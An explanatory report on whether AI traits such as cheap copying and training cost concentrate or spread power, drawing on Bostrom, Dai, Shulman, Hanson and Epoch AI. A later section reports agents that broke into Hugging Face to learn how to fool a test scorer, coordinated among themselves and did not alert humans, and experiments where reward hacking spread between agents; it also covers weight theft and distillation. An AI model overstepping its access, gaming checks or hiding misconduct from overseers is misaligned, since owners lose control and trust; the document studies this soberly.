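# Do copyability, legibility, modularity and training cost predict whether AI concentrates or spreads power?

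## What is being predicted, and from which properties?

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI will concentrate power or spread it among many rivals. Much of the disagreement depends on four traits of AI systems: how easily people can copy them, how well people can understand their inner workings, whether they have separable parts, and how much they cost to train. Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from some of these traits.

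A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers. Copying it costs almost nothing, yet few organisations can make the best models. People can therefore reach opposite predictions, expecting models to end up everywhere if they focus on how easily the file is copied, or a handful of owners to pull away from everyone else if they focus on how few organisations can make one. Easy copying also helps the owners, who can run a hundred thousand instances of a model while their rivals have none.

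### One power or many

The extreme case of concentration is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) has nearly the same definition, with the word "independent" added. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

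A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided that enough people follow and enforce it to act together globally. Any number of agents can pursue their own aims within a singleton, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. We therefore can't tell how much say an ordinary person has just from knowing that a singleton exists.

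Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that wastes the resources being competed for. But if a singleton goes wrong, so does the whole civilisation. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can cite better-run societies as examples. A bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it, and Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might keep it in place for ever.

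He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence was the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the number of sovereign states has risen even as international bodies have grown. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

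A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman's framework for sorting arguments about the arrival of advanced AI, describes the present world as multipolar but potentially unstable. Hoffman assumes that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton but a singleton never turns back, because it has both the motive and the means to suppress any rival. We can't test this assumption against history, since no empire has ever had the powers in Bostrom's definition. If it holds, the existence of many powers at a given date is only weak evidence about the final outcome.

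Hoffman's framework also separates three situations: a singleton may be infeasible or require too many resources, it may be so easy that one forms without anyone trying to build it, or it may be feasible only with extraordinary effort. In the third situation, forecasts can affect the outcome, because an actor who believes a singleton is possible may commit large resources to controlling it or to stopping someone else from doing so.

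Bostrom saw a breakthrough in AI as one plausible route to a singleton, if it gave one agency so large a lead that it could prevent the others from catching up. He later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination. This advantage doesn't guarantee a singleton, because a state that holds it might decline to use it. A singleton could also form by treaty without any of the parties ever having been far ahead.

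### Four levels at which to count

The question "One or many?" can't be answered until we say whether we are counting AI systems, the firms that own them, states, or people, because these counts can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a single firm runs a million AI systems, all copies of one model. The count of a million is open to dispute. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same utility function (the same ranking of possible outcomes) will coordinate so well that they amount to a single agent, in which case the million systems would count as one. If the copies don't coordinate this well, the firm may have to manage many separate agents.

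A technology can also even out power among states while taking it from the people they rule. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell predicted that the bomb would make the few states that possessed it military equals, since none could conquer another, and would rob the "exploited classes and peoples" of all power to revolt.

The same could happen with AI. If the number of firms selling equally good models rose from three to twenty, power would spread among firms, but a worker whom any of those models could replace would be in a weaker position. A government that nationalised its country's leading developers would reduce the number of powerful firms, but might become as powerful as a rival state. Among individuals, Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), free software has an equalising effect only for people with the hardware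 and skill to use it, and may benefit technically sophisticated users most.

### The four properties

Copyability is how easily and exactly someone can duplicate a trained AI. Human skill can't be copied easily or exactly, since every new surgeon needs years of training and none is quite like the last. Bostrom argued that copies of AIs and of uploads, which are human minds scanned from a brain and run on a computer, would need no time to mature, and that a population of uploads might double within days. The available hardware limits how many copies can run at once.

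Legibility is how well someone can determine an AI's knowledge, goals and future behavior by inspecting it. It depends on who is inspecting. A developer with access to a model's internal workings may learn much that a customer, who sees only its answers, cannot. A government inspector or a rival firm can see only what others let them see or what they steal.

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that different people can build, own and replace separately because the parts meet at standard interfaces. Bostrom imagined a future economy in which minds rent arithmetic, language and even personal decision-making from specialist suppliers. Modules that followed a common standard would work together better and so earn more, which would create pressure to standardise. But he granted that standardisation might be almost unworkable if a mathematics module had to fit one particular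 language module, and both had to fit the module that makes decisions.

Training cost is the largely one-off expense of producing a model, and it doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. It excludes the cost of inference (running the trained model to get output), which the developer pays each time someone uses the model.

Of the four properties, modularity and, to a large extent, legibility belong to an AI's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its components and the paths by which information passes between them. Training cost belongs to the way people make and sell AI. It depends on the price of chips and electricity, the size of the training run the developer chooses, and how much the developer can borrow from published research, so the same architecture may be far cheaper to train a few years later. Copyability is partly technical, because a digital model can be copied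 exactly, but who can copy it depends on data centre security, contracts, copyright, and whether the developer releases the file.

A rich firm can afford to guard its models well, and a strong state can forbid their export. When either does so, the existing distribution of power makes the models hard for outsiders to copy, so it would be circular to cite that difficulty as the cause of the distribution.

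### Who may copy

Two terms from economics help clarify the puzzle about cheap copies. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A published theorem is non-rival and non-excludable. A model that customers can reach only through a company's website is itself just as non-rival, but it is highly excludable.

Bostrom classed software and knowledge of algorithms as non-rival, and discussed the old worry that firms will not pay to create such things if they cannot exclude others from using them. Trade secrecy and patents let firms exclude others and collect monopoly rents, the extra profit that comes from having no competitor. Even without either, the originator of an idea can get some reward, because copying takes time and effort, which gives the originator a head start. The originator may also own something that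 the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that works out how to reach awkward deposits of ore. The company still benefits if others copy the technique, because it owns the ore.

Computing hardware plays a similar part in AI. It is a rival good, because capacity that one user takes is unavailable to others. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone may download and run the file of trained parameters, so the developer can no longer exclude people from it. Owners of large data centres still have an advantage, because they can run more copies of the model.

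This report therefore distinguishes owner copying from rival copying. Owner copying is duplication by whoever controls the model, typically to do more work with it. Rival copying is duplication by the owner's competitors, whether they steal the file, find it leaked or download it with permission. Distillation is a looser form of rival copying, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of the owner's model to acquire some of its abilities. The result is inexact, but the competitor doesn't need the original file.

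Easy copying can concentrate power or spread it, depending on excludability, which is how well an AI system's owner can keep rivals from copying the same file. If exclusion is strong, only the owner can make more copies, and the owner gains from them to the extent that they stay loyal. If exclusion is weak, everyone can make copies, and the owner's lead shrinks to a head start plus whatever hardware the owner has.

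Hoffman drew a similar distinction by asking how AI developers make their money. If they do best by selling each advance as soon as it is marketable, any buyer with enough capital can match the leaders, which favours a multipolar outcome. If they do best by keeping their advances and using them for further research, the leading project may pull ahead of the rest. In an intermediate case, a developer might keep its methods secret but rent out the model's labour, and wealthy competitors could then hire that labour to build an AI of their own.

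### Weapons, power plants and competition

The idea that a technology's traits shape politics is much older than these debates. Orwell began his essay by complaining that hardly anyone had asked how difficult atomic bombs were to make. President Truman's remarks suggested that making them took an enormous industrial effort, of which three or four countries were capable. While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that almost anyone could have one once physicists had worked out the science. Orwell thought that if they had been right, the distinction between great and small states would have vanished and the state's power over the individual would have greatly weakened.

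From this, Orwell concluded that an age will tend towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades in the second. He credited the flintlock musket with making the American and French revolutions possible, because it was fairly effective and so simple that people could produce it almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it and it was easy to smuggle. After that, in his account, every development favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945.

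He allowed for exceptions, and added that a simple weapon strengthens the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". His rule also concerns weapons, whereas AI may be what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. It may affect power through wages, prices and administration as much as through war.

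In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner widened the question beyond weapons. He discussed claims, common at the time, that nuclear power leads to authoritarian government and solar energy to freedom and equality, and he distinguished two versions of such claims. In the strong version, a technology cannot work without a certain political arrangement, while in the weaker version it is only more compatible with one arrangement than with others. Most arguments about AI and power are of the weaker kind. People argue that a cheaply copied model makes some distributions of power easier to reach or keep, not that such a model cannot exist under a dictatorship.

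Many historians and sociologists of technology came to reject technological determinism. They argued that the history of an invention is full of competing visions, false starts and choices that could have gone otherwise, and that talk of where a technology "leads" hides the people who make those choices. Allan Dafoe, whose 2015 work on determinism tried to reconcile the two camps, accepted much of this description but denied that it settles the larger question. In February 2025 Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Dafoe argued that many groups may ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage by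 using it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe's mechanism suggests when to expect the determinist claims to hold. When competition is fierce, a technology's useful traits will tend to win out whatever people would have preferred, but people have room to choose when it is slack. This condition has two limits as a guide to who ends up with power. Competition explains why everyone who can adopt a technology does so, but not how many can, which requires something like Orwell's question about cost. The mechanism also depends on there being rivals. It could help to bring about a singleton, but would then stop operating because a singleton has no rivals.

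### What a successful prediction would need

Orwell's essay holds up well as a forecast because it is specific. He named a property, the difficulty of manufacture, using evidence available at the time, and said in which direction it would shift power and whom it would affect. He did fairly well on the number of powers: the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, a slow spread among states with large industrial or scientific resources. He did badly on subject peoples, whose outlook he thought "still more hopeless". Within about thirty years, most of the European colonies in Asia and Africa were independent. He had assessed the property correctly, but it supported a good prediction about power among states and a poor one about the power of empires over their colonies.

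A prediction about AI must likewise give a direction, name the level at which it counts power, and specify an outcome that could prove false. Someone must also measure the property before the outcome is known, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a technology must have been the centralising kind. For example, an analyst might record what frontier developers, the organisations whose models are at or near the best in existence, spend on training this year. The analyst might then predict that, if this spending triples, fewer firms two years from now will have a model within six months of the leader's. This outcome is a count of firms by their lag, the time a follower needs to reach a level of capability that the leader has already reached. Researchers already measure such lags.

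The claim "AI is easy to copy, so power will spread" is hard to test because it leaves out who may do the copying, whether the power belongs to firms or citizens, and what would show the claim to be wrong. Bostrom's hypothesis is also hard to test, because it sets no date for the singleton. No number of years spent among rival powers could refute it, so the evidence has to come from nearer outcomes, such as whether the leaders' advantage over their followers is growing.

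## What follows if an AI's owner can copy it at will?

There are two main arguments that a developer who alone can copy a very capable model will gain power at the expense of others. The first is that the developer pays for training once and every copy benefits. The second is that copies sharing their owner's aims may be able to work together in larger groups than people can.

### Train once, deploy many

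Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expressed the argument about scale as a simple equation. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes only a few dozen. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. It can also train a better model, so each copy does more with the same hardware and total output more than doubles.

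To see by how much, let T be the compute (the amount of calculation) that goes into training, I the compute that goes into inference, and f(T, I) the resulting output, such as lines of code of a given quality. Epoch AI assumed that for a given model, output is proportional to inference compute, because twice as many copies do twice as much work:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) depends on training compute alone. Epoch AI also assumed that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other without changing output. If they divide training compute by x, they can make up for it by multiplying inference compute by x^c:

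f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Developers can trade compute used in training against compute used in running the model in several ways. They can train a small model for unusually long, so that it takes less compute to run than other models of similar ability. Or they can use less compute on training, have a weaker model produce many answers to each question, and pick the best. The exponent c gives the rate of exchange between the two uses of compute.

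The second equation holds for any x, so we can set x equal to T, which gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first equation, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c, and doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, which would make that factor about four.

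Suppose the world has 20 units of compute and c is 1. A single owner who puts 10 units into training and 10 into inference produces 10 × 10 = 100 units of output. If ten owners have 2 units each and split them the same way, each produces 1 × 1 = 1, and together they produce 10, a tenth as much from the same hardware. If c were 0.5, the single owner would produce about three times as much as the ten combined. Smaller differences in compute also lead to larger differences in output. With c at 1, a firm with 60% of the compute would produce more than twice as much as a firm with 40%.

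The single owner's advantage comes entirely from running one well-trained model on all the hardware. Ten owners could do the same by pooling their training compute and each running the joint model on its own chips, and together they would produce 100 units. Licensing could have the same effect on total output, but the licensor might keep most of the gain. Each unit of inference compute yields 10 units of output with the well-trained model and 1 with a home-made one, so a licensor without competitors could charge up to about nine-tenths of what its customers produce. It would then collect most of the profit even though the hardware had many owners. Competing licensors would drive the price down, although high fixed costs may limit their number to a few.

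The trade-off also has a limited range, since in practice developers can usually exchange training for inference over only a few factors of ten. Epoch AI showed that returns still increase if the exchange works only while the ratio of T to I stays between two fixed bounds, because a growing owner can raise both together. A harder limit is that every product needs a minimum amount of computation. No model can produce a token (a word or part of a word) with less than about one arithmetic operation, but if returns increased forever, the computation needed per token would eventually fall below that.

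More training eventually stops helping with a given task. If each of the ten owners had reached that point, the single owner would have no advantage on that task. The argument applies best to work where larger training runs still improve results, which may include frontier research, and worst to routine work that cheap models already do well enough. It also leaves out prices, and a firm that quadruples its output of translations will probably have to sell them for less.

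Epoch AI also applied the equation to an imaginary economy in which AIs make chips and all the output goes into making more. Growth keeps accelerating because new chips both run more copies and train better ones. We can apply the same equations to two owners who don't trade, assuming that c is 1 and each devotes half its chips to training. One starts with half the other's chips and half its accumulated training compute. By the time the leader's stock of chips has grown about sixfold, its lead has widened from twofold to more than fivefold. Chips in this economy never wear out and nothing else runs short, so these figures only illustrate a tendency.

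### Why firms stop growing

Epoch AI's equation assumes that a million copies do a million times the work of one. Human organisations rarely scale so well, but in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) gave a reason why organisations of AIs might.

Larger firms have an advantage in many industries. They spread their fixed costs over more customers, and a network becomes more useful as it grows. Even two monopolies in different industries could gain by merging, since each would stop charging the other a monopolist's price. Yet companies tend to grow to a certain size and then stop. Dai's explanation was that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, largely because they want different things. Employees know things their employer doesn't and may have private reasons to hide them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the employer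 as the principal and the employee as the agent. Firms spend heavily on audits, supervision and incentives to contain it.

Dai imagined a company whose workers are all copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as a person) loyal to the chief executive. One copy could ask another what it knew and trust the answer. This arrangement needs only a loyal original and the ability to copy it, whereas in other proposals different AIs merge their aims. Dai expected such companies to grow much larger than today's, and on grounds of efficiency alone he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy. He thought some countries might foresee this, nationalise all their productive resources, and put them under one AGI loyal to a leader or a small group. They could then outcompete countries that refused.

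A reader of Dai's post noted that Bostrom had already made many of the same points in his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also argued that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. If he is right, an owner who copies its AI also makes the AI harder for rivals to copy, because fewer people could leak the owner's secrets.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument "quite compelling" for human-level AGI that people can align, but questioned how much of the difficulty of coordination comes from differing aims. In his experience of large companies, coordination was hard because the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand. Loyal copies would still have to tell one another what they were doing, and copies with different jobs would still know different things.

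Dai replied that a giant firm could avoid most of this cost by running its divisions as if they were separate companies. The head office would step in only where coordination would help, for example by having one division supply another at cost. The firm would then do at least as well as the separate companies it replaced. Shah objected that the firm would lose the information gained from seeing which independent firms fail, though he guessed that this loss was small. By the end he was more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that agents with identical values could still coordinate badly.

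They disagreed more about politics. Shah pointed out that companies already want to merge and that the law often stops them, so he expected the danger to come from governments. He thought a government that ran the economy through one AGI might be acceptable if voters kept control of it, but not if they lost control, for instance because AI-made propaganda won every election. Dai thought that countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies are inefficient, and that this motive would disappear if the largest organisations became the most efficient. He recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs.

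Shah replied that, apart from war, a country does not vanish because its economy is less efficient, so no process of selection would force every country to centralise. Dai granted that his first model was too simple and made the weaker claim that countries that resisted would lose influence over the long run. This allows for many independent states over a long period, some of them much poorer than others. The Soviet example also counts against Dai's argument, as he acknowledged, because the theory that favoured central planning turned out to be wrong.

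### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an owner might produce loyal copies of emulations, which Bostrom calls uploads, and keep them loyal. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The sacrifice matters because much of the gain comes from deleting copies. A person's productivity varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The operators of an emulation could save its state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The operators could also educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation,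 and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would accept such a system, but emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape it.

The same methods could secure loyalty. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved original, so the operators could learn what the original would do by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, and by inspecting their software directly. Because new experiences might later change a copy's values, the operators would delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh copy of the saved original.

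Shulman expected competition to spread this arrangement. As people made more copies, wages would fall until they barely covered hardware rent, and even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. In some economic models of emulation, economies double every few weeks. At that rate, a country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them within weeks or months. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. A war that killed 90% of the winning side would be a catastrophe for a population of individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses by copying.

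A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies made from one saved state, and might assign one to watch each resident. Shulman thought it could use them either to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian regime. He also thought that two countries that distrust each other, each run by its own superorganism of copies, could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Regularly resetting the inspectors to their saved states would keep them from carrying secrets home. Many powers could join such a system, forming a singleton by treaty.

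In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale, as in a team or a firm, but much less in a nation or the world. He understood Shulman to be treating a mind's values like a small file that could be stored separately and kept the same everywhere. Hanson doubted that values separate so neatly from the rest of a large mind. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

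He also thought a single template would make the group much less able to adapt. If one copy spends years learning surgery and another spends years learning tax law, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that does best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in it.

Hanson's third objection was that property rights, contracts and trade already achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributed to shared values. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. It would need some willingness to accept the deal, but much less than devotion to a superorganism. Hanson granted that all the workers in an occupation might be copies of one intensively trained emulation and would coordinate somewhat better as a result. He concluded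 that organisations might become somewhat larger, but saw no reason to expect one that encompassed civilisation.

Dai, comparing his own argument with Shulman's, thought AGI could avoid the problem of relying on a single template. With emulations, the best worker for each task may be a different person with different values, but copies of an AGI could probably specialise while remaining loyal to the whole. Today's language models give this some support, since the same model can draft a contract or debug a program depending on its instructions. But this doesn't show that its loyalties would stay fixed as its instructions and experiences vary.

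### A few families of copies

Hanson (2016) later worked out what a world of copied minds might look like without a superorganism. In *The Age of Em*, the central unit is the clan, all the copies of one original human. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Employers need only the best candidates for each job, because they can copy them as often as they like. Firms are larger than today's and have higher market shares.

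In Hanson's scenario, no clan rules the world. Members of a clan trust one another more than we trust our families, but shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs. Hanson thought strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, because a ruler could run faster than its subjects and put copies of itself in positions of trust. He nevertheless described many competing cities and firms.

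If a thousand people out of billions were the equal suppliers in a labour market, the ability to sell labour would be more concentrated than ever, even though a market with that many equal suppliers would be highly competitive by ordinary standards. Most of the copies would not be rich, since competition would push almost all wages to within about four times the cost of the hardware. Copying would also upset the usual way of sharing political power, because a clan of copies could win an election under "one em, one vote" by making more voters.

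### Do copies cooperate, and for whom?

None of these writers had many capable AI copies to observe. By 2026 developers were running them in large groups, and one accident gave investigators an unusual record of how such a group behaves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

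OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The agents cooperated extensively. They divided up work, put particular agents in charge of shared resources and let others veto plans. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from. The investigators noticed no free-riding. Of the 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, over 90% soon took part in it. The agents also got in each other's way. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and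 another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent.

OpenAI got no benefit from this cooperation. Most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept cheating. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. Dai's argument needs copies that work well together and are also loyal to their owner. These agents often worked well together but were not loyal, and their ability to cooperate made the disloyalty more damaging.

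We can't tell from the incident whether the agents cooperated because they were copies. Many of them had a common interest in the same method of cheating, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The minority running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, so cooperation was not limited to copies of one model. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warned that these readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

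Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents influence one another in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so that a correct program would fail it. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

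Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was planted to always cheat. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

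A test of the model on its own would have found it fairly obedient, but most copies disobeyed once they had seen one another's work. An owner who follows Shulman's proposal to test a saved state and then copy it would therefore have to test copies in groups, under conditions like those they will work in.

Shulman's other safeguard, restarting from a saved state, works better in Vaid's data. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting removed most of the effect, but it also discarded whatever the first agent had learned and not written down.

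Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Better training may therefore prevent cheating from spreading this way. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cited another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating on such a task is also very different from plotting against an owner.

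Copies can also differ in their aims because people give them different instructions. In *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic described an experiment inspired by behaviour in real deployments. Researchers gave three instances of the same model incompatible jobs by telling each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling it about the other two. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues more generally that agents in a group can hold different information and pursue goals that diverge from those of whoever delegated the work. This is the difficulty that Dai expected copying to remove.

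Even agents that want the same thing may coordinate badly, as Hanson said. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models can often predict what a partner will do but fail to act on the prediction. This may improve with training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models specifically for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Such training would make an AI workforce more useful to its owner if it is loyal, but also more dangerous if it is not.

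### The same mistake everywhere

A workforce of copies is also weak because its members tend to fail in the same way at the same time. If each reviewer misses one flaw in ten, three reviewers who make their mistakes independently will all miss only one flaw in a thousand. Three copies that always miss the same flaws will still miss one in ten, so the second and third add nothing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the general point to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, whose 2021 work on "algorithmic monoculture" dealt with institutions that make the same errors because they all rely on one model.

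Even different models share many errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Copies of one model would presumably do worse. The size of such effects is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated effect can almost disappear when an analyst changes the assumption about how often independent models would agree.

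Similar reasoning can also cause trouble even when each decision is sensible. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that share a resource with limited capacity. If they all reason in the same way from the same history, they tend to use the resource at the same time and overload it. If each instead decides at random whether to use it, with the right probability, demand stays near capacity and overloads are predictable.

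For an owner with rivals, the most serious weakness that copies can share is one an enemy can exploit. An input that deceives one copy of a model is likely to deceive every other copy that receives it, whereas someone bribing human officials usually has to bribe each one separately, on different terms. An army or civil service of copies might therefore collapse all at once, even if it is free of ordinary corruption.

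The owner could run two independently trained models so that one flaw is less likely to disable everything, but under Epoch AI's equation, splitting its compute equally between them would halve its output. In the earlier example, a single owner with 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference produced 100 units of output. If the owner divides both equally between two models, each produces 5 × 5 = 25, for a total of 50. Two versions adapted from one trained model would reduce output much less, but they would probably share many of the original's flaws.

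## What follows if rivals can copy it too?

An owner's advantage from copying lasts only until its rivals can run the same model. Suppose a leader puts 10 units of compute into training and 10 into inference, while a follower puts 1 into training and 5 into inference. Under Epoch AI's equation, with c at 1, the leader produces 100 units of output and the follower 5. If the follower obtains the leader's model and runs it on its own chips, it produces 50. The leader's advantage shrinks from twentyfold to twofold, the ratio of their inference compute.

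A real follower gets more or less of this gain depending on how it copies. It may download weights (a model's trained parameters) that the owner has released, or steal weights the owner has kept private. It may also distil the owner's model by training on its outputs, or rebuild the capability from published or leaked methods.

### Four routes to a copy

A follower that downloads released weights gets an exact copy of the trained model, which it can run, study and adapt without asking anyone. It usually doesn't get the training data, the training code or the practice problems, so it can alter the model far more easily than it can build a successor. The owner can attach conditions to the release. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under its own licence, which restricts commercial use above certain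 revenue ceilings. But a licence only restrains people the owner can sue, and the owner can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Most leading US developers keep their best weights private and sell access over the internet. The model remains non-rival, since one customer's question leaves it unchanged for the next. But the developer can exclude people, because the weights stay on its computers and every request comes through an account that it can refuse to open, charge more for or close.

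Stealing private weights gives the thief the same file that a public release would. The thief may lack the specialised software needed to run the model well and can't openly sell the model, but neither problem would deter a government that wanted it for its own use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security, the highest meant to stop the most capable states. They thought developers could not yet reach that level and would need government help to do so.

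Owners can limit how many people have access to the weights and how fast data can leave the building. The chip maker AMD (2026) puts Kimi K3's weights at about 1.56 terabytes. Moving them would take about three and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but almost five months if the connection were capped at a megabit per second. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, though it did not claim that its new security standard would stop a state specifically targeting it. The best-known leaks of weights have involved people with legitimate access. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta offered it to researchers, and in 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

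Distillation avoids these defences because the copier doesn't need access to the weights, as the think tank CNAS noted in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). But the copier can learn only from what the model's answers reveal. Many US developers therefore hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models write before answering, because it is especially useful for training.

Owners can also ban suspicious accounts, demand proof of identity and slow down heavy users. But a distillation query looks just like a legitimate one, according to *DistillGuard* (2026), so owners have to search for patterns across many accounts. Owners also depend on one another's defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's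 model with weaker safeguards.

Distillers need the same answers that a developer sells, so an owner could stop distillation completely by selling to nobody. Lawfare, a legal website, made this point about export controls that the US government placed on two Anthropic models and later lifted. The controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept everyone from using the models.

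A follower that re-creates a capability learns only what works, and must supply its own data, chips and engineers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described a recurring cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and the others work out the main advance and reproduce it. OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. By May 2025 an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had matched it on the paper's tests. Owners can try to keep their methods secret and their staff from leaving, but methods leak. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

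Copying may help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. Epoch AI argued that reproducing a leader's innovations and training on its outputs mainly help developers who have little compute catch up. To overtake the leader, they would have to improve their own algorithms and data faster than the leader does.

### How much does distillation help?

OpenAI told members of Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US developers' work, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report gave much larger figures:

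| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
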